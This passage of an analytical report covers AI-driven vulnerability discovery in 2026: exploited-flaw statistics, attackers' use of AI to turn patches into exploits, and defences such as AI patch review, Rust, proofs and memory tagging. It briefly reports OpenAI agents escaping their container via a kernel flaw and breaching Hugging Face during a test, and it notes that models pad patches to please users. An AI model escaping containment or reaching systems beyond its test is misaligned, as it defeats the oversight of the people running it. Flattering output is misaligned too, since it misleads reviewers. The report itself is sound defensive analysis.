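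OpenAI pays people to do some of the maintainers' work. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme in which engineers from Trail of Bits check what OpenAI's models find, remove duplicates, and write patches and tests. By June they had worked on 19 open-source projects, found hundreds of security issues and had dozens of patches merged. OpenAI says that its models produce many false positives and that engineers reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it. The bottleneck has therefore partly moved from the maintainers to the engineers, who are also scarce.

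AI-driven discovery can let developers who control their software's updates patch flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI reports that it found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, three of which Google fixed within days of introducing them. It also reports finding a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before this year's Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the patch, which is plausible if the teams had been relying on the same flaw.

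### Whether AI-written fixes are correct

A good fix should close the flaw without breaking anything else, and preferably correct the same mistake in nearby code. AI agents can check whether the flaw is closed by running the exploit again. That check would have caught the error in OpenAI's early Linux run, where one exploit in ten relied on a different flaw from the one its patch was meant to fix. Rerunning the exploit wouldn't reveal that a patch had slowed the network or stopped an old device from working.

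There is much less evidence about AI-written fixes than about AI-found flaws. Kroah-Hartman's figure that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time doesn't separate fixes from reports. He also says in his slides that models tend to produce what will please the user and pad their patches with comments and long descriptions, which gives reviewers more to read. Kicinski had hardly ever seen a fix for an AI-reported bug cause trouble for a real user, but people may have written many of those fixes. Engineers were involved in OpenAI's dozens of merged patches, and the company doesn't say how many others the maintainers rejected.

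Fixes from before the AI surge weren't always reliable either. The KVM flaw that Yomtov disclosed came from an incomplete fix in 2022. Developers released the new fix in stable kernels on 17 November 2026. Eight days later, according to TecAdmin, Debian 13 had it but Debian 12 and Ubuntu didn't.

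## Whether real attacks have risen with the discoveries

A late patch does harm only if somebody attacks the machine before the patch is installed. Software developers disclosed about twice as many flaws in August 2026 as in January, but attackers used only a tiny share of them. Some of the main counts of exploited flaws show an increase and others don't.

### The rise in disclosed flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Business Standard. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti put the year's total at about 95,000 by 10 November, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The two counts may not be comparable, because Goettl counted assigned CVE numbers, which an organisation can reserve before it publishes a flaw. If they are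 comparable, the monthly pace more than doubled after July.

The number of flaws Microsoft fixes each month jumped in July 2026. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026), a Chinese news article, lists 206 fixes in June, 622 in July, a record 1,411 in October and 1,235 in November. Business Standard puts July at 642, and KrebsOnSecurity puts November at 1,093 because it leaves out 142 flaws in the Edge browser. Edge shares much of its code with Google's Chrome, so some of its flaws also appear in Google's totals. The rise is large by any of these counts. By November, Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws that year, compared with 1,111 in the same months of 2025, and it credits AI with helping to find them.

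In July, Oracle issued a record 1,449 fixes, and Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Chrome's 3 November release fixed 213 flaws, and the next one fixed nine. Single releases vary too much for this drop to show that Chrome is running out of flaws.

Google's staff had reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws. When developers find a flaw first, most attackers learn of it only from the patch, so a large number of fixes can make users safer if they install them quickly. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November, including 535 that let an attacker gain privileges. It knew of attacks on only one of the 1,093, a flaw in Outlook.

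### Three counts of exploited flaws

CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Business Standard reported in July that it showed no rise in 2026. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported a clear rise. VulnCheck keeps a third, much longer list. The Next Web (2026) gives its total for the first half of 2026, and longform.social (2026) gives the one for 2025.

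| Count | What it includes | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Flaws of any age, added when CISA has evidence of attacks | – | 217 by 10 November | No rise by late July |
| VulnCheck | Flaws that VulnCheck learned attackers had used | 884 | 495 by the end of June | Up 12% |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 | 141 by the end of August | Up 67% |

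These results can all be true. CISA adds old flaws as well as new ones, so attackers could be using more new flaws while the catalogue grows at the same speed. The July comparison also left out August, when Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had used, twice this year's monthly average. Goettl's 217 is about 21 a month, but without a matching figure for 2025 it doesn't show whether the catalogue has grown faster since July.

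Google's count is the most useful for judging the effect of this year's discoveries because it covers only newly disclosed flaws. It reached 141 by the end of August, compared with about 85 at the 2025 rate. Google warns that the monthly numbers are so small that one vendor's release schedule or one group's campaign can shift them, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). A difference of 56 over eight months is harder to dismiss, although it reflects only what one company can see.

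The rise was entirely in flaws that Google rates as high risk. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 8 other exploited flaws a month in both years. Disclosures of high-risk flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August.

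Zero-days account for less of the rise than n-days. Attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, but without August the 2026 average would be about 9. Subtracting zero-days from the total gives roughly 3 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and nearly 7 in 2026. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to search for new flaws.

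A simpler explanation, which doesn't require attackers to have AI, is that they may be using about the same small fraction of a much larger supply of flaws. Of the flaws disclosed in 2026, 0.23% were in Google's exploited group. The 2025 share was probably a little under 0.28%, if that year's total was slightly above 45,207. Under either explanation, more discoveries would have led to more attacks, even though defenders made most of the discoveries.

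### Attacks that the counts miss

All three counts include only detected attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned in its earlier review of zero-days, which counted 100 exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, that the totals may change as investigators discover past incidents. Suppose attackers use 20 new flaws every month, and investigators learn of half of them within the month and the rest over the following year. A count made today would show 10 for last month and 20 for the same month a year earlier. Even if attackers had used 30 last month, the count would show 15, which still looks like a fall. Such delays can hide a rise, but they can't explain the rise that Google found.

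Attackers can also avoid detection by using a zero-day on only a few targets. CERT-EU describes an August 2026 report that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, used a Windows zero-day against defence organisations. Spies have good reason to save such a flaw for important targets, because each use risks exposing it.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI isn't yet good enough to find many important ones, or that attackers are finding them with AI and hiding it. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many researchers are also searching with AI. The first is hard to accept after OpenAI's October run on Linux. His argument against the second is weaker for the strongest models, since nobody else had publicly reported most of the flaws found in that run. A third possibility is that most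 attackers lack such a model or don't need one.

Access to AI seems to be an obstacle for attackers. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's view that the cost of good models and computing power is one of the main barriers. Some attackers steal access instead. Google's incident responders have investigated break-ins to cloud accounts in which thieves ran up AI charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

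An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). AI can also help steal passwords, as when one attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Such a theft can do serious damage without adding to a list of newly exploited flaws.

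### Cases in which attackers used AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool, though an attacker still needed a valid password. It used an exception that the tool's developer had written into the login rules, a logic flaw of the kind that fuzzers miss.

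The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google was highly confident that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script. The criminals had planned a mass attack, but Google reported the flaw to the developers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

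The clearest evidence comes from November. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server running exploit_agent, a program connected to several language models. The program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it without a person's approval. As of September, Google had not seen a fully autonomous system like this in real attacks.

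Investigators had the program itself, so AI's role here is hard to doubt, but how well the AI worked is less certain. The server held data stolen from victims, apparently mainly French websites, but it also held password-guessing scripts, and a comment in the settings labelled the AI part a "pilot". Some of the data may therefore have come from older methods.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a case with many more victims. In late August, attackers were already using two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers as zero-days. Researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Three days later, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the intruders took control of the whole Windows network within minutes. Riley reports that the attackers are believed to have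 used AI to write their exploits too, but gives no evidence for this.

Some state-backed groups have been trying similar methods. According to Google, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Another group, UNC2814, posed as a security expert and asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to help look for flaws in router firmware. Google can read prompts sent to its own model, so its account is direct evidence of attempts. However, Google doesn't connect either group's prompts to a successful break-in.

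Other attackers use ready-made AI tools meant for security testers. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. These tools can exploit simple flaws and adapt to a target's responses, but they are noisy and therefore easier to detect. AI also produces many exploits that don't work. Hundreds appeared online after developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, so counting published exploits would badly overstate the danger.

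Attackers can also benefit from flaws that defenders find with AI. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. In 2004, Rescorla described this risk of publishing flaws.

However, AI-found flaws don't seem unusually likely to attract attacks. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) describes this as roughly the rate for vulnerabilities overall. Both VulnCheck's list and Google's probably omit many AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

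### Few cases involve system software

None of the documented exploits that attackers built with AI targeted a kernel, hypervisor or driver. The closest case is the router firmware, where there is evidence only that attackers searched for vulnerabilities.

Attackers do use flaws in system software. Lazarus used its Windows zero-day to install a rootkit, which is malware that hides deep in the operating system, and Microsoft saw limited attacks with Dirty Frag. Goettl estimates that about four in ten of this year's exploited flaws are in operating systems, browsers, server platforms and similar software. But CERT-EU doesn't mention AI when describing the Lazarus attack, and Microsoft's report is not evidence that the Dirty Frag attackers used it.

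The OpenAI agents that escaped their container through a kernel flaw in July then breached the company Hugging Face, but no outside attacker was directing them. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for a security test. The incident shows that such an attack is possible outside a laboratory, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals attempt one.

Some attacks target the programs that run AI agents. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, about half of them in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. Attackers have used only a handful. One of these, in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, let them take over the host machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google hasn't yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure.

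Kernel cases may be few partly because most kernel flaws help only attackers who already have access to a machine. Investigators may also find the first break-in but never learn how the intruder gained root access.

### Whether harm has risen

Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said in July, "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets". Data in the CISA catalogue supported his claim at the time. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reached a similar conclusion from data for the first half of the year, calling AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

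Britain's NCSC is much more worried about what comes next. In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" (Professional Security, *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, 2026). Help Net Security reports that in December, after OpenAI's models had solved the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to patch within hours rather than days and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

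The two sides disagree less about the past than these quotations suggest. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (techUK, 2026) reports that the NCSC's own annual review found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The NCSC's warning is based mainly on what the models can do, while Childs was describing what attackers had done by July. Google's figures have since weakened his case, but they show a rise of only about seven exploited flaws a month, while monthly disclosures grew by thousands. Attacks on newly disclosed flaws have probably increased, and attackers' use of AI may be one cause, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

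Better data could settle more of this:

- **Dates of first use.** Counting flaws by when attackers first used them, and comparing each month after the same delay, would remove much of the distortion from late detection.
- **Victims.** One flaw may affect three organisations or thousands. The number of break-ins that began with a software flaw would be a better measure of harm than the number of flaws.
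- **Earlier use of AI-found flaws.** When defenders find a flaw with AI, they could search old logs and malware for signs that someone had already exploited it. Frequent matches would support the view that many attacks go unseen.
- **What intruders do once inside.** Investigators could record how often an intruder used a kernel or hypervisor flaw, and whether the attacker's servers or an AI company's logs contain evidence that a model helped.

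The most informative evidence will come after an open-weight model with skills like GPT-6 Astra's appears, probably in 2027, because attackers' lack of access will then be a much weaker explanation for why attacks haven't risen. If break-ins through software flaws still haven't risen six months later, Childs's view will be much harder to dispute.

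## Defences that do not depend on flaws staying hidden

Hiding a flaw protects users only until somebody else finds it. Developers can instead remove flaws, keep new ones out, or limit what an attacker gains from those that remain. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, both expect these defences to give defenders the advantage in the long run.

### The long-run argument and the replies to it

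Mozilla's April 2026 blog post *The zero-days are numbered* begins by explaining why attackers have had the advantage. Fuzzers and other automatic tools found some kinds of flaw, but finding others took an expert months of reading code. Developers couldn't read all their code that closely, while an attacker could spend months looking for a single flaw that the tools had missed. If a model can find both kinds with little effort, attackers gain much less from that search.

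Defenders also have some advantages. They can search code for flaws before releasing it, when nobody can attack it yet. Their fixes don't have to stay secret to work, and once a fix is in the source code, every later copy of the program includes it. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* adds that defenders can give AI agents direct access to their code and can use the strongest models before attackers have comparable open-weight ones. Access to the code gives Linux's defenders no advantage, though, since attackers can read it too.

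One reply is that a fix is permanent only in the source code. A home router that never updates keeps its flaws until someone throws it away. AI discovery can only make such a device less safe, because it helps attackers find flaws that nobody will fix.

Developers also keep adding flaws. Suppose that in each release they fix a fraction f of the flaws in a program and then add a new ones. The number of flaws, S, stops changing when the fixes equal the additions, so that f × S = a, or:

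S = a / f

If developers add 100 flaws per release and fix 20% of the existing ones, the program will settle at 500 flaws. A better search tool that raises the share fixed to 50% cuts the total to 200. If reviewers also keep out half of the new flaws, the total falls to 100.

An attacker still needs to find only one flaw. If the chance of finding each flaw is 0.5%, reducing the number of flaws from 500 to 100 lowers the attacker's chance of finding at least one from 92% to 39%. That is a real gain for defenders, but the program is still far from safe. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's stronger claim that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now find them all. This could be true of code that has stopped changing, but in a program still being developed, the number of flaws reaches zero only if developers stop adding new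 ones.

### Whether models will follow the path of fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues base their optimism partly on the history of fuzzing. When fuzzers were first used at scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. But fuzzers now mostly help defenders. OSS-Fuzz, for example, continuously tests important open-source projects so that their developers can fix the flaws it finds.

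AI models resemble fuzzers in one important respect. A developer who searches first should remove most of the flaws that an attacker with the same tool would find.

In other respects, language models are more useful to attackers than fuzzers were. An expert had to turn a fuzzer's crash into an exploit, whereas OpenAI's October pipeline did this itself for most of the Linux flaws it reproduced. Language models can also read patches, which fuzzers can't. The Russian news article *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can use some Firefox fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. A fix can therefore help attackers target users who haven't installed it.

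Fuzzers also improved slowly, so developers had time to work through the flaws a given tool could find, whereas a new model may uncover another set within months. Fuzzing a program usually requires someone to write code that feeds it inputs, and in the past mainly the program's maintainers did this. A model can write that code for unmaintained programs too.

So the comparison is a fairly good guide to the long-term future of well-maintained software that updates itself, but a poor one to the next few years or to abandoned software. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, since they think attackers could gain the most in the short term if AI companies are careless about releasing models.

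### Firefox's attempt to find its remaining flaws

Firefox's developers have published the most detailed account of an attempt to find and fix every flaw that AI can detect in a large program, though Firefox isn't system software. The attempt began in early 2026, when Anthropic sent them a flaw it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. They confirmed it and asked for more. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that they received over 100 bugs, including 22 security flaws, and brought in several engineering teams, as they would for a security incident.

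*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla's developers built their own system to search for flaws, using the machines they already used for fuzzing. Each agent got one file to examine and had to produce a test that demonstrated any flaw it claimed. The developers also built a process for removing duplicates, judging severity and getting fixes to users. This took many rounds of adjustment, but afterwards they could easily switch to a better model.

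Some agents looked for ways out of the sandbox in which Firefox runs each website. The developers let these agents rewrite the code inside the sandbox, to imitate an attacker who had already used another flaw to take over that code. Fuzzers are known to be bad at finding sandbox escapes.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and then 423 across the browser's April releases.

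| How the April bugs were found | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

AI models therefore found at least four-fifths of them. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 in Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. It doesn't mean anyone had an exploit. Mozilla gives this rating to any bug with certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free error, because building an exploit for each one would take time away from fixing them. An attacker would also usually need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

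More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla mentions long working days over several months. Few open-source projects have a hundred developers, so the search, which took fewer resources, is easier for others to copy than the rest of the campaign.

The campaign didn't find every flaw. In May the developers wrote, "We haven’t bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". According to Antipov, they released over seven times as many security fixes between February and late October as in the same period of 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model then found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the developers had already used several generations of models to harden the browser.

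Neither company has said how much computing each search used, and some of the 81 flaws may be in code written since April, so finding 81 rather than 180 doesn't show that the flaws are running out. The result does show that many flaws existed in April that Mythos Preview couldn't find, even though Mozilla said then that it knew of no kind of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't.

Counts of Firefox CVEs won't settle the question either. Mozilla used to group bugs its own staff found, so three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 such bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its staff find, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). That change would raise the number of advisories even if the browser had no more flaws than before.

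### AI review before merging

In the formula above, searching old code raises f. Reviewing new code before it becomes part of the program lowers a. It also avoids the race between patches and exploits, because no user is running the flawed code yet.

Linux developers have had such a reviewer since March 2026, when Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others (Gushchin, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). Google pays for the computing, and the service started with its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The project describes Sashiko as a team of specialised reviewers. Some agents consider the overall structure of a change, while others look for security problems, memory-management mistakes, or operations that could overlap at the wrong moment. Their instructions, first written by Chris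 Mason of Meta, include separate advice for different parts of the kernel. The system checks findings in several stages to remove false alarms.

LinuxBot, in *The Sashiko patch-review system*, quotes Gushchin's own test of Sashiko. He gave it the patches that had introduced 1,000 recent bugs, which developers had since fixed. It found 53% of the bugs, and human reviewers had missed all of them.

That comparison favours Sashiko, because the sample included only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so their score had to be zero. The test doesn't count the bugs that people catch and Sashiko would miss. It does show that adding Sashiko to human review could catch about half of the bugs that now get through, if it performs as well on new patches as it did on old ones. Halving the rate at which new flaws enter the kernel would eventually halve the number it contains.

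False alarms are harder to assess. Sashiko's documentation puts them "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and calls most of them debatable. It doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patches contain a bug and Sashiko detects 53% of them, or about 27. If 20% of its findings are wrong, developers will also get about 7 false alarms. If it wrongly flags 20% of the 950 good patches, they will get 190, or about 7 for every real bug it detects.

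Developers who used the review tool soon after its launch disagreed about its value. Lorenzo Stoakes and David Hildenbrand, who work on the kernel's memory management, thought it raised too many false alarms, and Stoakes asked for a delay before it became part of their routine. He had got better results by running Mason's instructions himself. The same patch can get different comments on different runs, so a clean review is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

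By November, Sashiko had completed about 191,000 reviews, and nearly 500 kernel CVEs mentioned it, according to Linux Stans. The number of CVEs is a poor measure of its benefit, because bugs that developers fix before merging never get a CVE. BPF, where AI review started early, is the only part of the kernel whose maintainer claims to be fixing bugs faster than reports arrive.

Torvalds has noticed that more AI-related work now reaches him during the merge window, the period of about two weeks at the start of each Linux release when he accepts new work. In the several weeks that follow, he should receive only fixes. Developers submitted 19,671 changes in the merge window for Linux 7.4, up from 16,267 for the previous release, though he thought some of the increase came from developers who expected 7.4 to receive long-term support. Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to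 AI* quotes him as "*much* happier with the flood of AI-triggered work going into the merge window". Changes that arrive then get weeks of testing before the release, while late fixes get little and can introduce new bugs.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language such as Rust removes the need to search for memory-safety flaws, a large class, because the compiler either rejects the code that would cause them or adds checks that stop the program before they occur. How much this would have helped in 2026 depends on the flaw. The table gives a judgement for several of the flaws already described, based on how each one worked.

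| Flaw | What went wrong | Would a memory-safe language have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| GhostLock | The kernel used memory after releasing it | Yes, in code that follows the language's ordinary rules |
| FFmpeg's slice counter | The program wrote outside the memory for a picture | Yes, though the program might stop with an error |
| SMC-D | The kernel wrote past the end of a shared region | Probably, if the code recorded the region's size |
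| PwnEscape | A guest changed a length, and the host copied too much | It would have stopped the copying but not the change |
| OpenBSD's TCP flaw | The kernel wrote to an invalid address and crashed | Perhaps, but a failed check can also crash a kernel |
| Copy Fail | The kernel wrote to a valid page that it should only have read | Only if the code had marked the page as read-only |
| mcp-remote | Text from a stranger became part of a command | No |

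Most software for AI agents is already written in memory-safe languages such as Python and JavaScript, so a move to such languages would not fix its worst problems. A memory-safe language also does not protect code that has to use raw memory addresses, as the flaw in the memory-safe virtual machine monitor showed.

The main difficulty is rewriting existing code. Linux has nearly 42 million lines of code, almost all of it in C. Mozilla was an early developer and user of Rust, but says it can't stop all other work to replace decades of C++ code, especially as Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw.

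Developers can reduce the number of new memory errors without a huge rewrite by using Rust only for new code, as Google has done with much of Android. This approach made most sense when old code seemed to get safer with age, because people had already found its worst flaws. But Copy Fail was about 9 years old when it was found, GhostLock 15 and OpenBSD's TCP flaw 27. AI searches have made old code a more urgent problem, but they are also the cheapest way to deal with it, so they complement writing new code in Rust.

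### Machine-checked proof

For the properties it covers, a proof can replace the assumption that flaws are hard to find. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, whose developers completed its main proof in 2009. They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with software that checked every step, that the C code does this for every possible input. Further proofs showed that any kernel meeting the specification stops programs from reading or changing each other's memory without permission.

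This kind of proof would have been a good defence against a mistake like Copy Fail. If Linux developers had proved that a user who can only read a file can never change it, the proof would have failed in 2017, when they made the last of the changes that caused the flaw, and they would have had to find out why.

seL4's proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes and that the code that starts the machine is correct. It doesn't rule out every timing leak, where one program learns something from how long another takes. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, which is a large part of why seL4 can be so small, but the proof doesn't cover them. A company that wants to run Linux applications on seL4 would normally put a complete Linux system in a virtual machine, with all of Linux's flaws. The proof would then help to isolate virtual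 machines from each other, and so would replace the isolation assumption more than the search assumption.

Proofs are rare because they need specialists and years of work, and a change to the code can mean redoing part of the proof. AI might reduce this work. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, so a model can fail thousands of times without doing harm. However, the checker doesn't verify that the specification describes what users need, so proven code can still allow something the developers forgot to forbid.

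### Memory tagging and layers of isolation

Some defences are designed to make remaining flaws useless to attackers. Memory tagging, which recent iPhones have, replaces part of the assumption that flaws are hard to exploit with a check in the processor. A blind guess at one tag works 1 time in 16, so two independent guesses both work only 1 time in 256. These odds don't depend on how much AI reduces the work of preparing an attack.

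Memory tagging is weaker against someone who attacks many phones at once. An exploit that needs one guess would still work on about 6,250 of 100,000 phones, though failures on the other 93,750 would give the manufacturer plenty of evidence of an attack. In the usual design, every 16 bytes of memory has a 4-bit tag, which takes up about 3% of the memory. The processor also has to support tagging, so it can't protect the old devices that need it most.

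Firefox provides unusually direct evidence that changing a program's design can defeat AI-driven attacks. In JavaScript, many objects share template objects called prototypes. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering a prototype in the browser's privileged main process. The developers made these prototypes unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. When they later read the records of their AI searches, they found many attempts to escape this way that the change had stopped.

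The code that enforces a boundary can have flaws too. The same searches found a gap in the checks on data leaving RLBox, which Firefox uses to confine third-party libraries. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents, using GPT-6 Cyber and other models, combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines in the company's own tests. A layer adds the most protection when little code enforces it and when a flaw in the layer above doesn't help an attacker get through it.

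Antipov also describes a plan at Mozilla to release fixes for flaws inside the sandbox and fixes for sandbox escapes at different times, so that an attacker who needs both kinds of flaw can learn about only one from the latest patches and has to find the other alone. Mozilla hasn't announced when it will start. It has already moved to weekly updates and now keeps the tests for a security fix private until users can install the fix, because a test can show an attacker how to trigger the flaw.

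### What operators can do now

Most companies can't choose the language their kernel is written in, but they can shorten the time they spend running software with known flaws. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible, and treating library updates that fix a CVE as urgent. Administrators should also check which kernel version is running, not just which one is installed. When more than 250 OpenAI staff searched over 100 of the company's service areas for flaws, follow-up checks showed that some merged fixes weren't yet running everywhere.

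Operators should run code from customers, contributors or AI agents in a small virtual machine, which withstood the public Dirty Frag exploit when an ordinary container didn't. They should also switch off nested virtualisation and deny containers permission to manage the host's network wherever these aren't needed, because several of the year's exploits relied on one or the other.

Companies that write their own software can search it with models that are already on sale. OpenAI's experience suggests building a way to test the findings before starting a large search. OpenAI could reproduce only 19.5% of its agents' findings on running software, although some of the rest may have failed because the test system lacked something. After this testing, false positives fell to 0.81%. Another 37% of findings were duplicates, and the company paused sending reports to its engineers until it got better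 at removing them. OpenAI reported these figures about its own systems, but they fit Mozilla's experience that the process around the model requires most of the work.

Carlini and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance how they will handle a critical flaw in a product they no longer support but acquired by buying its developer. If they can't find people to repair it, they can move to a supported product and, until then, block outsiders from reaching the old one over the network.
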